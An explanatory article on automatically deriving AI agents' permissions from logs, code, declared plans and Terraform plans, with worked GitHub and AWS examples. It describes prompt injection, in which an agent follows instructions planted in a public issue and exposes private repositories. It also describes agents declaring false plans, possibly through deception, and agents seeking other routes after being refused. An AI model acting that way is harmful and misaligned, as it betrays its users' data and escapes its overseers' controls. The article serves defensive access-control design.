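# Deriving an AI agent's permissions automatically from its declared plan of action

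## What permissions an AI agent holds and what deriving them means

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a goal by using tools. It might read files, query a database, edit code or send messages, and after each step the model chooses what to do next. Each action requires a permission, the right to perform one operation on one resource, such as writing to one code repository. Agents often hold far more permissions than their present task needs, because people usually set the permissions in advance to cover every job the agent might someday get.

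Automatic derivation would replace that advance guess with a computation. One component, the deriver, turns some description of the job into a set of permissions, expressed as a policy, which is a machine-readable statement of what the agent may and may not do and under what conditions. A second component, the enforcer, sits outside the model, checks each action against the policy and blocks whatever the policy does not allow. Engineers already know how to build enforcers for many services, but it is much less settled whether a deriver can supply them with the right policy.

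### How an agent comes to have access

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the centre of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A surrounding program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool call.

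Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents the same loop with an example request to fix the failing tests in one source file. The model first runs the tests, and three fail. It then reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and reruns the tests, which now pass. The model finds the right edit only after seeing the results of earlier calls.

In this arrangement, the model requests tool calls and ordinary code executes them. According to Anthropic, the model determines which tools to call, while the developer controls "whether those calls are allowed to execute". An enforcer can therefore check each request before it is executed. If the enforcer refuses a call, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed.

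A declared plan, by contrast, does not restrict the agent unless something enforces it. The plan is the set of steps the agent says it will take, stated before it acts. Codex includes a planning tool, but the model writes the tool's input, so the plan is model output like any other. Many outside tools connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to discover and call tools. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox does not cover these tools, so they have to enforce their own limits.

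*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes two ways an agent can get authority over outside services. A user can delegate access, so that the agent acts on the user's behalf, or an organisation can give the agent its own managed identity, much like an employee account. Real systems offer mixtures of the two. The security firm Compass Security lists three ways for an agent to sign in through Entra, Microsoft's identity service: as itself, on behalf of a user, or through a user account created for the agent.

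Teams often fail to settle which of these applies. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that the ambiguity tends to surface during an incident, when the logs may show which tool ran but not who authorised it or under what role. An agent can also have a valid sign-in and still lack authority for the action it is about to take. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, separate authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorization, which determines whether the action is permitted for that person and task.

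### Roles, scopes and least privilege

Organisations usually bundle permissions into roles, which they assign to people or programs. GitHub, the code-hosting service, has five roles for each repository, in order of increasing access: Read, Triage, Write, Maintain and Admin. Applications request scopes, which GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* defines as "named groups of permissions". They do this under OAuth, a standard that lets an application act in a user's account without the user's password. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* explains that a scope limits an application's access and never grants it more than the user already has.

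The application then holds a credential, usually a token, which is a string of characters it sends with each request. Anyone who obtains the string can use it, which is why GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* tells users to treat tokens like passwords.

Security engineers judge an agent's permissions by the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They were expanding a list of five that Saltzer had drawn a year earlier from Multics, an early multi-user computer system, according to the history in *Security Design Principles* (2012). They compared least privilege to the military rule of need-to-know. Their main reason for it was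 that it limits damage, since an error can do no more harm than the permissions behind it allow. They also argued that if fewer programs hold a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine after it is misused.

Saltzer and Schroeder's wording ties privilege to a job, but organisations have mostly settled for giving people access by role. An employee's duties change over months while individual tasks change by the hour, and somebody would have to specify, approve and withdraw access for each task. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability also weighs against access per task, because it requires protection to be easy enough for people to apply routinely and correctly. Employees are also accountable for how they use access beyond what a task needs, and the prospect of an audit restrains them.

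The result is many unused permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, which found that identities used only 1% of the permissions they held, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows were over-privileged. Unused permissions also tend to accumulate. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the first use looks read-only. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so the team adds more write access than it intended and moves on. Microsoft advises building an agent's roles around discrete tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, rather than around teams or organisation charts.

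The old compromise is harder to justify for agents. A general-purpose agent may do several unrelated jobs in an afternoon, so a role wide enough for all of them is too wide for each. The threat of an audit doesn't deter it. It also reads text from strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in that text as if they came from its user. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorization. An attacker who has no access uses the user's access through an agent that holds it legitimately. Security researchers call this pattern the confused deputy. An agent's unused permissions are riskier than an employee's, which mostly lie idle, because anyone who can put text in front of the model can try to use them.

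### A coding assistant with a broad token

An example from Parkinson and colleagues, which later sections also use, shows the mismatch. A developer connects a coding assistant to GitHub through GitHub's MCP server and signs in with a "classic" personal access token that has the "repo" scope. This scope gives full read and write access to code in public and private repositories. The developer asks for a summary of the open issues (bug reports and requests) in repository A. The task needs two read-only tools, one that lists issues and one that reads an issue. The token makes about 40 tools available, 16 of which can write, in every repository the developer can reach.

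GitHub (2026) announced in January that the server reads a classic token's scopes when it starts and hides any tool they do not cover. The default configuration in the server's June release contains 41 tools (GitHub, 2026). Two of them look up teams and need a different scope, leaving 39 available.

Let N be the set of permissions the task needs and G the set the agent has been granted. Two differences then measure the error:

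- Over-grant, G − N: permissions given that the task does not need.
- Under-grant, N − G: permissions withheld that the task does need.

Parkinson and colleagues' worked case gives the developer 50 repositories, 48 of them private. Of the 39 tools, 30 act on a single named repository. If each of these tools on each repository counts as one permission, and we assume the developer may write to all 50, G contains 1,500 such permissions and N contains two. The over-grant is 1,498 permissions and the under-grant is empty, so the summary will succeed and nobody will notice anything wrong. The excess is still dangerous, because an instruction planted in a public issue has reportedly steered an agent into publishing its user's private repositories.

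The next task is to fix a failing build in A. The agent needs to read the log of the failed job, read the code, create a branch, push a change to it and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change. G includes four of these five permissions, and its other 1,496 permissions are unnecessary for this task. It lacks permission to read the log, because the tool that fetches job logs is outside the server's default configuration. If the fault is in the file that defines the build workflow, the agent also generally cannot commit a fix, because GitHub requires a separate scope for changes to workflow files.

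These counts cover only the tools shown to the model. The token's "repo" scope also covers collaborators, deployment statuses and webhooks (automatic notifications to outside addresses), for which the default configuration has few or no tools. A program that obtained the token could call those functions directly. Hiding a tool from the model doesn't reduce what the token permits, so G should include everything the agent can cause to happen by any route.

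GitHub (2022) introduced narrower credentials, called fine-grained tokens, which a user can restrict to a single repository and to particular operations. A token limited to reading issues in A would fit the summary task almost exactly, although, like every fine-grained token, it could also read all public repositories. The same token would fail on the build fix, which requires write access. The developer could create a new token for each task, but GitHub caps the number at 50 per user, and fine-grained tokens still do not work for some common jobs, such as contributing to a public project when the user is not a member. A developer who tires of these limits can go back to the broad token.

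### What a deriver can work from

A deriver would choose the agent's permissions automatically, but it needs evidence of what the job involves. Five kinds of evidence are available, and they differ in who controls their contents.

| Input | In the running example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Past logs | Records of the tools that earlier summaries used | The operator keeps the records; earlier runs, good or bad, determined their content |
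| Program code | A script that calls the two issue tools | The programmer, or the model if the agent writes the script |
| The user's task | "Summarise the open issues in A" | The user |
| The agent's declared plan | "List the open issues, read each one, write a summary" | The model, and anyone whose text it has already read |
| Requests during the work | "I need the log of the failed job" | The model, and anyone whose text it has read by that point |

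The inputs that are easiest to trust tend to carry the least detail. A user who types "fix the failing build" has not mentioned a log, branch or workflow file, so a system deriving permissions from that request has to fill in those details. A plan supplies more of them, and a request made partway through the work can specify the exact permission. But the model writes both, and it reads material that attackers may have written. Parkinson and colleagues therefore treat the planning model and everything in its context, including tool descriptions, as potentially adversarial. When an agent asks its owner for more access, they want the explanation built from facts held by the credential-issuing system rather than from the agent's own account, which an injected instruction may control.

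A plan that the agent declares before opening any issues can reflect only what was in the prompt at the start, but if the agent revises the plan afterwards, the revision can reflect anything in the issues.

Proposals for automatic derivation differ on two questions. The first is how exact derivation can be. N looks obvious for the issue summary, but for the build fix it depends on what the log contains, which is unknown until the agent reads it. N may also not be unique, because GitHub's server has one tool that pushes several files and another that updates a single file, and either could make the same repair. A deriver that sets permissions early has to guess, and will tend to grant too much or too little. One that waits for the agent's requests can be more precise, but by then the agent has read more untrusted text.

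The other question is whether derived permissions still protect anyone when the declared plan is false, whether through a mistake, an injected instruction or deception by the model. A deriver computes what the plan needs, which matches N only if the plan faithfully reflects the task. Suppose a planted issue leads the assistant to declare that its summary requires reading the developer's 48 private repositories. A flawless deriver would grant exactly those 48 reads. The over-grant would be 48 relative to the task, even though it would be zero relative to the plan.

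## Learning permissions from records of past use

Policy mining derives an identity's permissions from its past actions rather than its intended ones. Cloud services commonly log each request with the identity that made it, the operation and the resource. A deriver can collect the permissions that appear in the log and write a policy that grants them and little else.

The argument for this approach is that past use is better evidence of need than anyone's description of it. D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024) observe in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* that administrators often write broad policies because they do not know exactly which permissions an application needs. Official documents may be no more reliable. Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026), in *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs*, describe "policy drift", in which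 permissions change over the years until actual access no longer matches the written policy. A log lists the operations used in real work, in the detail an enforcer needs. The operator, not the agent, controls the log, so an instruction planted in an issue today cannot alter last month's records even if it changes the agent's plan.

### How much access goes unused

The best-known measurements are the 2022 study of GitHub workflows and Microsoft's 1% figure for cloud permissions, from 2023. D'Antoni and colleagues provide a newer, smaller measurement from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform. They studied 11 roles from four accounts that their own colleagues had volunteered, using three months of logs from 2023. Their tool could remove 76% of the permitted actions on average, with a range of 50% to 99%, and still allow every logged request. In a separate test on six roles, removing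 actions unused for 180 days cut the permitted actions by 57% on average.

Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar (2022), in *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning for Generating Interpretable Cloud Security Policies*, compared the access links that policies allowed at eight commercial organisations with the links that people and services had used. The share of allowed links in use ranged from about 69% at one organisation to about 3% at another.

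These studies count different things, and none used a random sample, so the 1% figure should not be treated as a constant. They all found that large amounts of access go unused. Whether that access is also unnecessary is harder to establish, because a log covers only what an identity did during the recording period.

### From roles to attributes

The oldest form of policy mining produces roles. A role miner starts with a table of users and the permissions they hold or have used, looks for groups of permissions that many users share, and turns each group into a role. *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining* (Cotrini Jimenez, 2019) gives the example of a tiny organisation with a trading department and a technology department, where two roles, one per department, are enough to describe everyone's intended access.

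Roles become unwieldy when access depends on circumstances. *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* (Sanders and Yue, 2019) gives the example of a database backup that should run only at certain hours and from certain network addresses. A role made up of users, operations and objects cannot express that condition, but attribute-based rules can because they refer to properties of the user, the resource and the setting. For example, a rule might allow anyone who teaches a course to edit its gradebook, and it would apply to next year's courses without change.

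Xu and Stoller built the first miner for attribute-based policies, which took existing access lists or roles as its input. In *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2014) they adapted it to logs. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It reduces the log to distinct combinations of user, resource and operation, and notes how often each occurs.
2. It picks a combination that no rule covers yet and writes a rule describing that user and resource by their attributes.
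3. It tries to generalise the rule by replacing particular values with relationships. "Teaches CS601" and "belongs to CS601" become "teaches the course that the gradebook belongs to".
4. It repeats these steps until the rules cover the whole log, then merges and simplifies them and keeps the best.

Xu and Stoller demonstrate this on a log with three lines. A lecturer added a score to a course gradebook and read a score from it, and a teaching assistant on the same course added a score. The algorithm produces a single rule that lets anyone who teaches a course add and read scores in its gradebook. The teaching assistant can now read scores, although the log doesn't show the assistant doing so. Here the guess is right, because Xu and Stoller generated the log from a policy that contained exactly that rule.

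### What the miner minimises

Some guessing of this kind is unavoidable, since a log gives only a lower bound on what users are entitled to do. Xu and Stoller control it with a formula that scores each candidate policy, where a lower score is better:

Cost = S + w₁ × |G − L| / u + w₂ × r

S is the size of the policy, measured by the number of elements in its rules. The formula includes it because people find short policies easier to manage. G is the set of permissions the policy grants, L is the set that appears in the log, and u is the number of users. The last term, r, is the share of log entries that the policy would refuse. The administrator chooses w₁ and w₂ to set how much each kind of error matters.

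The formula uses L in place of N, the permissions that the task needs, which appears in the definitions of over-grant and under-grant. A miner never observes N. It can minimise the distance between the policy and the record, but this works only to the extent that the record resembles future work.

Suppose one week's log for the coding assistant has six lines. The assistant listed issues in repositories A, B and C, read an issue in A and another in B, and read a file in A. These repositories and a fourth, D, belong to the developer's web project. A narrow policy grants exactly the six logged permissions, using three rules with eight elements in total. A generalised policy grants 12 permissions, using one rule with four elements that lets the assistant list issues, read issues and read files in any repository of the web project.

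With a single user, the narrow policy scores 8 and the generalised one scores 4 + 6w₁. The miner selects the policy with the lower score, which is the generalised one whenever w₁ is below two thirds.

The following week, the assistant needs to list issues in A and D, read an issue in each of A, C and D, and read the log of a failed job in A.

| | Narrow policy | Generalised policy |
|---|---|---|
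| Permissions granted | 6 | 12 |
| Granted but absent from the first week's log | 0 | 6 |
| Needed in the second week but withheld (under-grant) | 4 | 1 |
| Granted but not needed in the second week (over-grant) | 4 | 7 |

Each policy makes eight errors, so the better choice depends on how the errors are weighted. If a refusal counts twice as much as an unnecessary permission, the generalised policy has the lower weighted error score, 9 against 12. If an unnecessary permission counts twice as much, the narrow policy has the lower score, 12 against 15. Choosing the weights requires a judgement about harm, which the record of past use does not contain. The count also treats all permissions alike, although reading a file of private code may expose much more than listing issues. Neither policy allows the assistant to read the job log, because the assistant had never read it before.

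### Sparse logs and real cloud records

Xu and Stoller tested their algorithm on artificial logs, so they could compare each mined policy with the true one. When the log contained every permission in the true policy, the algorithm reconstructed the policies in all four case studies exactly. When the log contained only 60% of the permissions, the mined policies had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones, compared with 0.6 for a policy that granted only the permissions in the log. Most of the remaining errors were permissions that the mined policies failed to grant.

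Real logs can be much less complete. Cotrini Jimenez studied one log from ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, and two from Amazon, and each contained less than 10% of all possible requests. (Xu and Stoller's measure counts only requests that the true policy allows.) From such logs, Xu and Stoller's method produced policies that allowed almost none of the requests they should have allowed.

Other miners made the opposite mistake and wrote rules that were too broad. Cotrini Jimenez describes an office where most French employees have used a certain permission but no French technician has ever asked for it. A miner that uses only the share of logged requests that succeeded will grant the permission to all French employees. The thesis proposes an algorithm called Rhapsody, which gives a rule a low score if it covers a sizeable group for which the log has no evidence. In most of the tests, Rhapsody's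 policies allowed more than 80% of legitimate requests and very few illegitimate ones.

Rhapsody treats wrong grants as worse than wrong refusals, because employees who cannot do their work report the problem, while nobody reports access they should not have. This argument is somewhat weaker for agents, because an agent that is refused access may try another route, and its operator may not learn that the policy was too strict.

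Sanders and Yue used a much larger record of 4.7 million AWS log events, which 38 people at a software company generated over 16 months. Their method looks for combinations of attributes that often occur together and turns each into a candidate rule. It scores the candidates by how many log entries they cover and how much unused access they would allow. It then keeps the best rule, removes the entries that rule covers, and starts again. To evaluate a policy, Sanders and Yue mined it from one period and applied it to the next, as if the company had put it into operation.

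They summarised the balance between the two kinds of error in a score, where 1 is a perfect policy. Their attribute-based miner scored 0.997, while a simple role-based method from their earlier paper, *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services*, scored 0.927. With 30 days of data, the attribute-based miner allowed more of people's later requests than the role-based method did with 120 days.

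These scores look better than they are because Sanders and Yue measure over-granting as a fraction of all valid attribute combinations, which numbered 510 million in most of their experiments. A policy that wrongly allowed 1% of them would score well on this measure and still permit about five million combinations that nobody used.

### Mining in commercial clouds

AWS offers policy mining through IAM Access Analyzer. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, an administrator selects a user or role and a period of up to 90 days. The service then reads the records in CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity, and drafts a policy containing the actions it finds. The administrator reviews and edits the draft, attaches it to the user or role, and can then remove the older, broader policies.

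The draft is incomplete. For some AWS services, the tool detects only that the identity used the service, so the administrator has to add the actions by hand. It does not identify individual actions in "data events", such as those in Amazon's S3 storage service, so the draft leaves out much of the work of an agent that reads and writes stored files. The draft also omits the permission to pass a role to another service, because CloudTrail does not track it. For many actions, the draft has placeholders that a person must replace with the names of resources.

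D'Antoni and colleagues' tool goes further by narrowing resources as well as actions. It starts from the customer's existing policy and tightens its values as far as the log allows, without changing the policy's structure. In their example, teaching assistants may at first upload files anywhere in a course's storage. The log shows uploads only to folders for graded work, so the tool restricts uploads to that area, but not to the exact file names in the log, since students will submit files with new names.

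D'Antoni and colleagues tested whether the tightened policies would obstruct later work by deriving them from the first part of each log and applying them to the whole log. One role's policy allowed only 62% of its requests when derived from the first 10% of the log, but the policies for all 11 roles allowed every request when derived from the first half. The policies derived from less of the log blocked requests because applications create resources at the start of their life and delete or move them later.

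Testing a mined policy on a held-out part of the log can detect only permissions the policy should have granted but didn't. Cotrini Jimenez explains in the thesis that logs mostly contain requests that people expected to succeed, so the held-out part includes few of the requests an attacker would make. An overly broad policy therefore passes easily. Cotrini Jimenez recommends also testing mined policies on requests that do not appear in the log.

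Kazdagli and colleagues tackled unused access, which they call "dormant" permissions, across whole organisations. They used constraint programming, in which software searches for a solution that satisfies a list of conditions, to sort users into new access groups. Each user must keep access to every datastore they have already used and must not have access to any type of data they have never worked with. Further conditions keep similar users together so that administrators can understand the groups. The companies withheld job titles, so a neural network estimated how similar users were from 6 to 12 months of behaviour. Both the old policy and the new groups must allow a request, so the program can reduce access but never add to it.

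With a modest number of groups, the program removed all dormant permissions in most of the eight organisations, although the largest needed 50 groups. Kazdagli and colleagues then simulated an attacker who takes over one to three accounts at random. The number of datastores the attacker could reach fell by 86% to 88% at the largest organisation but by only 8% to 22% at the smallest, where some users had legitimately used very many datastores. Mining cannot reduce the risk from broad access that is in regular use. Kazdagli and colleagues did not measure how often their policies would have refused later requests, so the results show the benefit of tightening permissions but not the disruption it might cause.

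### Rare operations and intruders

Some necessary operations are too rare to appear in a log. If a team restores a backup once a year, a policy built from a 90-day window of logs will usually omit that operation. The policy would then block the restore during an emergency, when a refusal does the most harm. A longer window helps only up to a point. Sanders and Yue compared windows from 7 to 60 days and found that longer ones generally allowed more of the operations users needed, but also more that they didn't need. Their overall score peaked at 30 days. Static analysis of a program's code can find operations that have never run and so are missing from any log.

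A log can also contain actions that should never have happened. If an intruder used an account during the observation window, a miner may treat the intrusion as normal work and grant the permissions behind it. D'Antoni and colleagues assume that their logs contain no malicious requests, arguing that developers often run applications privately before opening them to the public. This argument is weaker for an agent that reads text from strangers. An injected instruction produces log entries under the agent's own identity, and these may be indistinguishable from ordinary work. Even a failed attempt may matter, because Access Analyzer also reviews actions that AWS denied.

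To handle errors in the log, Xu and Stoller's algorithm can discard rules that score poorly, including those based on rarely used permissions, and report them to an analyst as suspected errors. This filter makes the problem of rare operations worse. A yearly restore and a single theft of data both look like infrequent use, so a threshold strict enough to exclude the theft is likely to exclude the restore too. A recurring attack may still pass the filter. If the assistant reads the same planted issue every morning, the resulting actions will soon be among its most frequent.

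Human review can separate these cases if the reviewer understands what the rules mean. Kumar and colleagues built a system called LANTERN to help with this. A language model writes the code that reads an organisation's log files, a conventional algorithm mines the rules, and a language model, prompted separately, explains them to managers in plain language. Because the language model does not mine the rules, it cannot invent one. It could still describe a rule inaccurately, and a manager who reads only the description would then approve a different rule from the one the enforcer applies. Kumar and colleagues tested the system on synthetic data, so its value to real reviewers remains uncertain.

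### Agents whose tasks keep changing

The most serious difficulty for agents is that their next task may be unlike anything they have done before. Sanders and Yue excluded software accounts from their data because these accounts behaved so consistently that simple methods could already produce tight policies for them. Producing such policies for people was much harder. The average user performed 168 different actions over the 16 months, and the variation between users was larger than that average. A general-purpose agent is software, but its work varies like a person's, so the good results for conventional software accounts probably do not apply to it.

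Mining by identity also merges tasks that have little in common. Suppose the coding assistant's log covers both issue summaries and build repairs in repository A. The summary needs two permissions and the repair needs five others, so even a perfect miner would grant all seven. The assistant could then create a branch, push code and open a pull request even when its task is to summarise issues. As the agent takes on more kinds of work, its mined policy will grow towards the broad role that mining was meant to replace.

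Operators could limit this growth by mining a separate policy for each type of task. A role-mining method by Gal-Oz and colleagues (2011), described by Xu and Stoller, does something similar. It uses logs that already group permissions by the high-level operation that required them, and it turns each group into a role. Separate mining would give the coding assistant one policy for summaries, with no write access, and another for repairs.

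This requires logs that record the task as well as the identity, and something must still decide the type of each new task. If the agent decides, an injected instruction could lead it to label a summary task as a repair and obtain the wider policy. The operator would again be relying on the agent's stated intentions, although a false label could gain the agent only permissions that some earlier type of task had used.

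A new type of task has no log to learn from, but an operator can create one with a trial run. In D'Antoni and colleagues' example, an instructor rehearses a course with broad permissions, then tightens them for the real one. The company in Sanders and Yue's study also allowed its users every action while it collected logs. An agent on a trial run would have its widest access while doing its least familiar work, so the trial would need to use copies of the data or be closely supervised.

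## Deriving permissions from code and infrastructure plans

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it, so it can find operations that don't appear in any log, such as a yearly backup restore. It also removes the need for a trial run with broad permissions, because a deriver can write the policy before anyone deploys the program.

A program is also unusually good evidence of intent, because the computer executes the same text that expresses what its author wants done. A user's request or an agent's plan describes work that something else will carry out, perhaps differently. But the intent may not be legitimate, and a deriver would grant a program written to steal customer records the access it needs.

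### From a line of code to a policy

In late 2025, AWS released IAM Policy Autopilot, an open-source tool that derives identity and access management (IAM) policies from source code. AWS refuses any request that no policy allows, so every application needs a policy, and its author must choose from more than 20,000 actions across over 400 services. According to *IAM Policy Autopilot* (Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), many developers avoid this work by attaching one of AWS's ready-made "managed policies", or by allowing everything and putting off tightening the policy.

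The tool first searches the source code for calls to AWS's software development kit (SDK), the library programs use to access AWS. A call's name does not always identify the service, since 1,257 of the 14,283 operation names belong to two or more services. For Python, the tool then checks the call's arguments to identify the service. For example, both S3 and a media-storage service have an operation named PutObject, but only the S3 version takes a "Bucket" argument. Finally, the tool looks up the permissions for each operation in AWS's official reference.

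Some necessary permissions don't correspond to any call in the code. Filieri and colleagues give the example of a short function that uploads a file to an S3 bucket (a storage container). The bucket encrypts its files with a key held in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), but this encryption is configured in a separate infrastructure file, not in the function's code. When the function stores a file, S3 requests a data key from KMS on the function's behalf, so the upload fails unless the function has permission to generate data keys.

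The tool finds these permissions in a table, compiled by AWS experts, that lists which operations trigger which others. A triggered operation may itself trigger more, so the tool repeats the lookup until it finds nothing new. Let O be the set of operations found in the code, and let F(X) be the operations that those in a set X trigger directly. The tool computes the smallest set D for which

O ⊆ D and F(D) ⊆ D.

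Such a result is called a fixed point because another round of lookups would not change it. In the upload example, O contains only PutObject. The first lookup adds the KMS operation GenerateDataKey, and the second adds nothing, so the search ends.

The resulting policy has two statements. One allows six storage actions on any object in any bucket. These cover the upload and options the function does not use, such as changing a file's access list. The other allows the function to generate data keys, but only when the request comes through S3. For each permission, the tool records the source file, line number and call that led to it, or the chain of triggered operations, so a reviewer can check why it is there. The same code produces the same policy unless AWS's reference changes.

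### How well the derived policies work

Filieri and colleagues tested the tool on 10 small synthetic applications, each written in four languages. For comparison, they found a minimal policy for each application by removing actions from the policy until the application stopped working. The derived policies were sufficient for nine of the ten. The tenth application queried Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, and that query triggers a request for database credentials. The experts' table didn't list this request, so the derived policy lacked the permission for it. AWS has since added the entry, but any other gap in the table would cause the same kind of failure.

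The derived policies contained on average 2.2 to 4.4 times as many actions as the minimal ones, depending on the language. The best possible selection of managed policies contained 51 times as many. Filieri and colleagues computed that selection from the known minimal policies, so a developer choosing by hand would probably do worse.

They also tested 12 handlers, the separate programs that respond to different events, in a production-style chatbot. They replaced each handler's policy in the live system with a derived one and ran realistic scenarios. Eleven handlers worked, but the other failed 12 of its 16 scenarios because it read its settings through a helper library, and the tool recognised only direct SDK calls. The release notes in NewReleases' *github awslabs/iam-policy-autopilot 0.2.3* list partial support for that library.

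According to the paper's abstract, the derived policies permitted about 60% fewer actions than those written by the chatbot's expert developers. But the paper's counts for the 12 handlers add up to 586 actions for the tool and 937 for the developers, or about 37% fewer. One handler accounts for most of that gap, and without it the difference is about 14%. For two handlers, the tool granted more than twice as many actions as the developers did.

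These comparisons count actions and ignore resources, which makes the tool look more precise than it is. The upload function reads its bucket's name from a setting at run time, so the tool substitutes a wildcard that matches every bucket. If the account has 50 buckets, the policy lets the function upload to all of them when it needs only one. That is 49 excess permissions if each action on each resource is counted separately, but none if only actions are counted, because the function does need to upload. The developers' own policies named specific resources for many of their actions.

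AWS has since reduced this problem for some users. In May, it announced that IAM Policy Autopilot can take resource names from an application's infrastructure files, where these exist (*IAM Policy Autopilot adds Java support and Terraform-aware policy generation*, 2026). Names that depend on a user's input will still be unknown before the program runs.

Other excess permissions are deliberate. The tool aims to include every action the application might need, so that people only have to remove permissions. In its launch post for *IAM Policy Autopilot*, AWS says the policies "prioritize functionality over minimal permissions" and recommends refining them later, for instance with the log-based Access Analyzer. Filieri and colleagues acknowledge that developers or agents may skip that step.

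The August 2026 release is slightly more restrictive. According to NewReleases' *github awslabs/iam-policy-autopilot 0.3.0*, the tool used to grant every action on a resource when the code called an unrecognised Python method on it, and it now grants none. The resulting policy may therefore grant too little rather than too much, but a missing permission at least produces an error that someone can see. The developers also removed the word "minimal" from some of the tool's descriptions because it was misleading.

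### Policies written by language models

A developer could instead ask a language model to read the code and write the policy. Filieri and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same 10 applications and asked for a policy that worked, even if it wasn't minimal. They tried three prompts and repeated each request five times. The first prompt gave no guidance about resource names, and 25% of the policies worked. The other two gave different instructions to use wildcards, and 90% of the policies worked with each, the same rate as the tool. Adding unrelated project files to the prompt, as a coding assistant might, lowered the success rate to 19% for the first prompt and to 83% and 88% for the other two.

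Some of the model's policies contained placeholders where a bucket name should have been. Others restricted access with conditions that do not exist in AWS, such as "redshift-data:DbName". Like the upload example, one application needed an indirect permission to generate data keys, which the model included in only one of 120 attempts. A model's training data also can't cover services launched after its training, and AWS added 1,760 operations in 2025.

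However, the model's policies for these small applications were tighter than the tool's, granting about 1.45 times the minimal number of actions. For the chatbot, the model granted about 1.4 times as many actions as the tool when told to use wildcards, partly because it sometimes allowed every action in a service. One such wildcard covered 148 actions. The model found the permission that the tool had missed in the failing handler, but it usually guessed the resource's name wrong, and the handler still failed in four of five trials.

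Most of these errors cause refusals, which developers notice. Language models can also write policies that run without errors but allow too much. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) asked Claude to translate access rules from English into Rego, a widely used policy language. A single prompt produced code for 77 of 372 rules, and all of it compiled. But the model dropped the ownership condition (such as "own records") from three of the five rules that had one, and the status condition from four of the nine that had one. These samples are very small, but the error is serious because a rule without its condition applies to more people or records than its author intended.

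Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy then split the work into steps and checked the code against the original sentence. This restored all the missing ownership and status conditions and raised the share of the 372 rules with a correct policy from 15% to 50%. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) found that models wrote valid policies easily but needed well-structured prompts to write precise ones.

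Another approach uses static analysis to find the permissions and a model only to write them up. In *ALPS*, Shin, Kim and Lee (2026) did this for 8,322 functions on three cloud platforms and reported 94.8% coverage in extracting the required permissions. The analysis is repeatable, but the deployed policy may differ from its output if a coding assistant is involved. AWS warns that an assistant may modify a policy it receives from IAM Policy Autopilot when it writes the deployment files.

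### How far existing policies exceed the code

Static analysis can also measure how much excess access developers grant when they write policies themselves. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) examined 789 open-source applications built for AWS Lambda, a serverless service that runs short functions on demand. These applications keep their code and permissions in the same repository, which makes them easy to compare.

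PrivLess traces the AWS calls that each function can reach, including calls in other files. It infers the permission for each call by a weighted vote among six methods, which draw on AWS's reference, SDK and documentation. It then compares the result with the developer's policy. PrivLess treats this policy as sufficient, so it discards any inferred permission that the policy does not grant. It also accepts some unexplained permissions in the policy if the function already uses the same service in a similar way.

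The developers had granted 538,390 permissions, of which PrivLess identified 1,896 as necessary. The 184 applications that used wildcards for actions account for about 98% of the permissions granted, and therefore for most of the excess. The medians of nine permissions granted and one required better describe a typical application. PrivLess found excess permissions in 376 applications, or 48%.

Sharing a policy between functions was a common cause of excess permissions. In 699 applications, one policy covered every function. In one of these, a task-management application, each of the five functions needed a single permission on a database table, but all five had the same six permissions, so the function that listed tasks could also delete them. Across the whole sample, 93 applications held permissions that could help an attacker gain further access, and only 19 needed them.

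PrivLess probably overestimates excess permissions somewhat. Like IAM Policy Autopilot, it misses calls made through third-party libraries, so it may count a necessary permission as unnecessary. Yeboah-Duako and Datta tested the reduced policies on five applications, one of which they could not deploy. They found that the reduction broke one function because of a call hidden in a third-party library. The test was limited because only 15 of the 31 functions worked on AWS under both the old and new policies. Many of the others failed or could not run even with their original permissions.

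### Permissions from a Terraform plan

Terraform, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure, produces what is almost literally a declared plan. A user writes files describing the servers, databases and storage that should exist. Terraform compares these files with what it has already built and produces a plan that lists every resource it will create, change or delete. The user can review the plan, save it and tell Terraform to apply exactly that plan.

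The role that runs Terraform often has administrator access because working out which permissions each change requires is tedious. In August 2026, AWS announced in *IAM Policy Autopilot now supports Terraform plan files* that the tool can derive this role's permissions from the plan. The tool matches each planned change to the operations Terraform performs to make it, then finds the permissions for those operations, as it does for source code.

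Akaike (2026), in *[Update] IAM Policy Autopilot now supports Terraform plan files*, tried this the next day with a plan to create one S3 bucket and one database table. Three of the generated policy's seven statements, which contained most of its actions, named the planned bucket or table. The other four used only wildcards. The policy allowed Terraform to create both resources but not to delete either, so it followed the plan more closely than any general "infrastructure" role would.

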